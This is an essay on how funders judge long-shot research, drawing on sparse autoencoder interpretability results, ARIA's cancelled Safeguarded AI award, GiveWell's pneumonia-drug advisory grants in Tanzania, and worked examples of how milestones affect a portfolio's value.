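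Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept part of the network at, or close to, random values. The partly random versions scored almost as well on how easily people can interpret their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One version could still move a limited distance from its random start, so it had learned something. Even so, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real concepts. The researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four standard designs found only 7 to 9% of them, and the fourth found 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

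Studies disagree partly because they compare sparse autoencoder features with different methods. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that the features compare well with a probe that reads only the last word or so of a text, but that their advantage shrinks against a probe that uses the whole text. The survey also reports a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, in which a direct method scored 84.5 and the equivalent method using features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

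Newer designs have not changed this result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beats earlier ones on a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders but does only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used. A funder whose milestone was the field's own benchmark would have counted this design as a success.

### The case for continuing

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind result that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors work better on new data when they rely on a few concepts, not whether the features are real. He expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody has the labelled examples that a probe needs. For example, a program that predicts people's jobs from their biographies may rely on their gender. A researcher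 who can identify the gender features could switch them off without collecting examples that separate gender from occupation.

Marks conceded that simply deleting gendered words also does well on that task, which made him less confident that the method would work on harder tasks. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up often if researchers made a serious effort to collect the missing examples. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision had rested on several failed applications and known faults, not on one experiment.

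*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes also fail on unfamiliar data when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Sparse coding, a related way of calculating which features are active, recovered concepts that the autoencoders missed, so the fault may lie in one part of the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues and the DeepMind team still see a use for features in exploring a model or dataset when researchers don't know what to look for. A funder could test that too, by comparing how many true discoveries researchers make per week with the features and with simpler tools.

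This evidence supports spending much less on improving dictionaries and making a modest grant for the task on which Marks expects the method to win. The test would compare it with word deletion and other simple methods from the start. In December 2025 the DeepMind team adopted a similar rule for all its work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying simple methods first and designing new ones only if those fail.

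### ARIA's cancelled second phase

A project can become less worth funding without any bad news about the project itself. The British research agency ARIA backs a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59m. The programme originally set out to give mathematical guarantees that AI systems would behave safely when they managed, for instance, an energy grid. One part of it would have adapted advanced AI models to do the modelling and checking. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's April call for proposals, offered £1m in total for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full plans, followed by a single award of £18m. ARIA chose two phases partly to reduce the risk of the large award, and warned that it might fund nobody.

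ARIA stopped the second phase close to the application deadline of 1 October 2025 and gave its reasons on 28 November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said that the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the capabilities the £18m would have funded would arrive "by default". He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win the award.

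ARIA's documents agree on the amounts. ARIA moved the £18m to open-source tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs rather than saving it, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann published in May 2026 after taking over as director. The cancelled phase therefore cost ARIA at most the £1m for the first phase, about 5% of the planned total for both, plus staff time. Applicants also spent time and effort, because ARIA had asked them for 30 to 50 pages and evidence that other funders would add at least £3.6m. The teams it invited included some that had received no money in the first phase.

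Some invented probabilities show why good news about AI could make the award less valuable:

| | Chance of the capability by the end of 2027, with the award | Chance without it | Difference the award makes | Cost per expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 60% | 10% | 50 points | £36m |
| After faster AI progress | 70% | 50% | 20 points | £90m |

The team is more likely to succeed in the second row, but the award makes much less difference because the team is also more likely to succeed without it. ARIA's criteria account for this by requiring a programme to aim at something that is unlikely to happen without ARIA.

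Dalrymple's reasoning was sound but incomplete, and ARIA doesn't appear to have published a probability forecast that outsiders could score. It had asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA could have published its own forecast in June 2025, along with the probability at which it would withdraw the award. Teams could then have decided whether a long application was worth the risk.

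General progress in AI was also unlikely to supply everything that the £18m would have bought. ARIA had made it a central criterion for the award to create a new non-profit with strong security and a board that would control the release of dangerous capabilities, which better AI models wouldn't do. When the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, ARIA could review separately whether general-purpose models can do the technical work and whether anybody has set up such an organisation.

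### Advice to Tanzania's government

GiveWell's lookback on the pneumonia programme in Tanzania left open how much the advisers had contributed. Between 2016 and 2022 GiveWell had recommended three grants for the programme, about $13m in total, to an organisation called Results for Development. The table gives the share of government clinics that had the pneumonia drug in stock, followed by the medicines that GiveWell used for comparison:

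| Medicine | March 2017 | May 2020 | March 2022 | Change, 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia drug (amoxicillin tablets) | 48% | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| Co-trimoxazole, another antibiotic | 73% | 70% | 92% | +22 |
| Malaria tablets | 97% | 92% | 100% | +8 |
| Zinc and rehydration salts | – | 69% | 59% | −10 |
| Iron and folic acid | – | 76% | 90% | +14 |
| Benzylpenicillin injections | – | 84% | 90% | +6 |
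| Paracetamol | – | 62% | 99% | +37 |

These figures only weakly support GiveWell's view that the supply of the other medicines rose more slowly. For four of the six, the data begin in May 2020, after most of the rise in the supply of the pneumonia drug. From then on, its supply rose more than that of three of the other medicines and less than that of the other three. Over the whole five years it rose far more than the supply of co-trimoxazole, but it started lower, and in the early years the grants paid for the drug itself as well as for advice.

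GiveWell considers zinc and rehydration salts a plausible comparison because, like the pneumonia drug, they were supplied under a UNICEF contract until 2016. This comparison gives an estimated programme effect of 20 points between 2020 and 2022, while iron and folic acid give −4 points. GiveWell acknowledges that it should have chosen the comparison beforehand and that zinc and salts give the most favourable estimate. Clinics can also stock zinc and salts separately, so a shortage of combined packs may have mattered less to the ministry.

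The surveys had other gaps. Nobody measured stocks before the first shipment arrived in December 2016, because GiveWell thought it would be wrong to delay a scarce drug. In 2017 the surveyors visited more than 600 clinics and looked at the shelves, but from 2020 they phoned about 250 clinics per round.

Better evidence came from asking how the advice had helped. The ministry had estimated demand from how much of the drug clinics handed out. Clinics that ran out handed out less, so the ministry bought too little. Results for Development added population and pneumonia figures, which increased the estimate by 35%. A ministry official spoke well of this work when GiveWell met him without the organisation present. The advice therefore probably removed a real obstacle, though nobody can say how much of the rise it caused.

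GiveWell's forecasts for the 2019 grant didn't help because none of them was about the supply of the drug. GiveWell gave a 40% chance that Results for Development or one of its programmes would be a top charity by the end of 2023, and 35% and 5% chances for two stricter versions of the same question. All three resolved as "no", and their average Brier score of about 0.10 looks excellent. GiveWell's *Results for Development — Childhood Pneumonia Treatment Program* (2019) explains that the grant was part of GiveWell's work to create future top charities. Forecasts of the share of clinics with the drug in March 2022 and of the date when the government would take over the buying would have been more useful. The government took over in 2024, and stocks have since stayed at about 80 to 90%, according to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026).

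GiveWell now estimates that the grants were about 9 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a range of 2 to 13, and would make them again. That estimate depends on its guess about how fast stocks would have risen anyway. After reviewing its advisory grants to five programmes, GiveWell (2026) plans to state milestones more clearly but give little weight to the share that a grantee meets, because good advisers change their plans when a government's priorities change. It also plans to spend less time on detailed models and more on judging a grantee's relationship with the government. That second change is risky because officials have reason to praise an organisation that helps them for free. Independently measuring results such as stock levels would guard against this.

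### Hits-based giving

Some funders accept that most of their grants will fail. Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016) set out this approach for Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time. Spending $1m to prevent 500 deaths for certain has the same expected value as spending it on a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky's examples of successes include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farm research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. Most of the measured value of DIV's early portfolio also came from a few projects.

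Karnofsky thinks the best opportunities are often those other funders have overlooked, so he argues against requiring strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, and for backing capable people with few conditions. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

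Famous successes can't show how often such bets pay off, because nobody keeps a comparable list of failures. Such bets are also prone to the optimizer's curse, as are the DIV Fund's estimates of reach. *Technical Support Units*, a critique of a $6m GiveWell grant for advice to governments, warns that such work always comes with "an enticing carrot of huge potential cost effectiveness". Karnofsky accepts that a funder following his approach may actually be overconfident, not just appear so. He recommends stating doubts openly and seeking out the best counterarguments. Forecasts complement these practices, and Open Philanthropy's staff wrote thousands of them.

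### How far milestones harm a long shot

Suppose a fund has 100 projects, each with a 10% chance of becoming a hit worth $60m. Each project costs $1m for a first stage and $4m for a second. The fund can pay for the second stage of every project, or only of those that pass a milestone. A good milestone passes 80% of the future hits and 30% of the other projects, and a poor one passes 50% of the hits and 40% of the others.

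| | No milestone | Good milestone | Poor milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that reach the second stage | 100 | 35 | 41 |
| Total cost | $500m | $240m | $264m |
| Hits | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Net value | $100m | $240m | $36m |
| Hits per $100m spent | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The good milestone loses two hits and saves $260m, so it pays for itself unless a hit is worth more than $130m. If a hit is worth more than that, Karnofsky's preference for few conditions makes sense if the fund has no other promising projects. If the fund has others, it should still use the milestone, because the $260m would buy more than two hits elsewhere. The poor milestone does worse than no milestone on both measures.

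Milestones are often poor because they specify the method as well as the result. ARIA avoided this by encouraging applicants to list many lines of research and telling them to expect to drop most of them. Researchers may also aim at the milestone instead of the goal. Prieto feared the same problem with scored forecasts, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes it for research tasks. A funder can reduce this risk by basing the final decision on a second test that the researchers haven't worked on.

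### Telling a long shot on course from a failed one

Both kinds of project can go for years without a success, so the funder has to learn from intermediate results. Before paying, it should estimate how likely the project is to reach a milestone if it will eventually succeed, and how likely if it won't. With the good milestone above, a pass raises the chance of success from 10% to 23%, and a miss lowers it to 3%. The second stage costs $4m and a success is worth $60m, so continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 6.7%. The funder should therefore continue after a pass and stop after a miss.

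If a hit were worth $200m, a 2% chance of one would be enough to justify continuing even after a missed milestone, so the fund wouldn't need the milestone. Some milestones are useless whatever a hit is worth, because almost every research group can publish three papers and almost every campaign can get a meeting with a minister, whether or not it will succeed. A detector that beats a linear probe on unfamiliar data or a line for the programme in a government's own budget is more informative.

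Supporters will often blame a missed milestone on a fault they can fix, and they may be right. The DeepMind team found it extremely hard to tell fixable problems from fundamental ones. A funder can ask supporters to name the fault, predict the result after the repair, and accept a date for the new test. The team's extra training on chat data was such a repair, and it closed half of the gap. If a project in the fund misses a second, equally informative milestone, the chance of a hit drops from 3% to about 1%.

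At each review, the funder should also look outside the project and ask whether a simpler method now does the same job, and whether the result is likely to arrive without its money. ARIA cancelled its £18m award before any second-phase team had started work, so no milestone could have prompted the decision.

Sometimes a project's goal changes instead. Supporters of sparse autoencoders first hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, but now mostly describe a tool for exploration. Exploration may be a good reason to fund them, but like a reminder programme cut back to the town clinics, it is a new proposal, with a smaller benefit and competing with different alternatives. ARIA was open about its own change of plan. It marked the old call as cancelled, gave the programme a new plan, and kept the original online so that anyone can compare the two.
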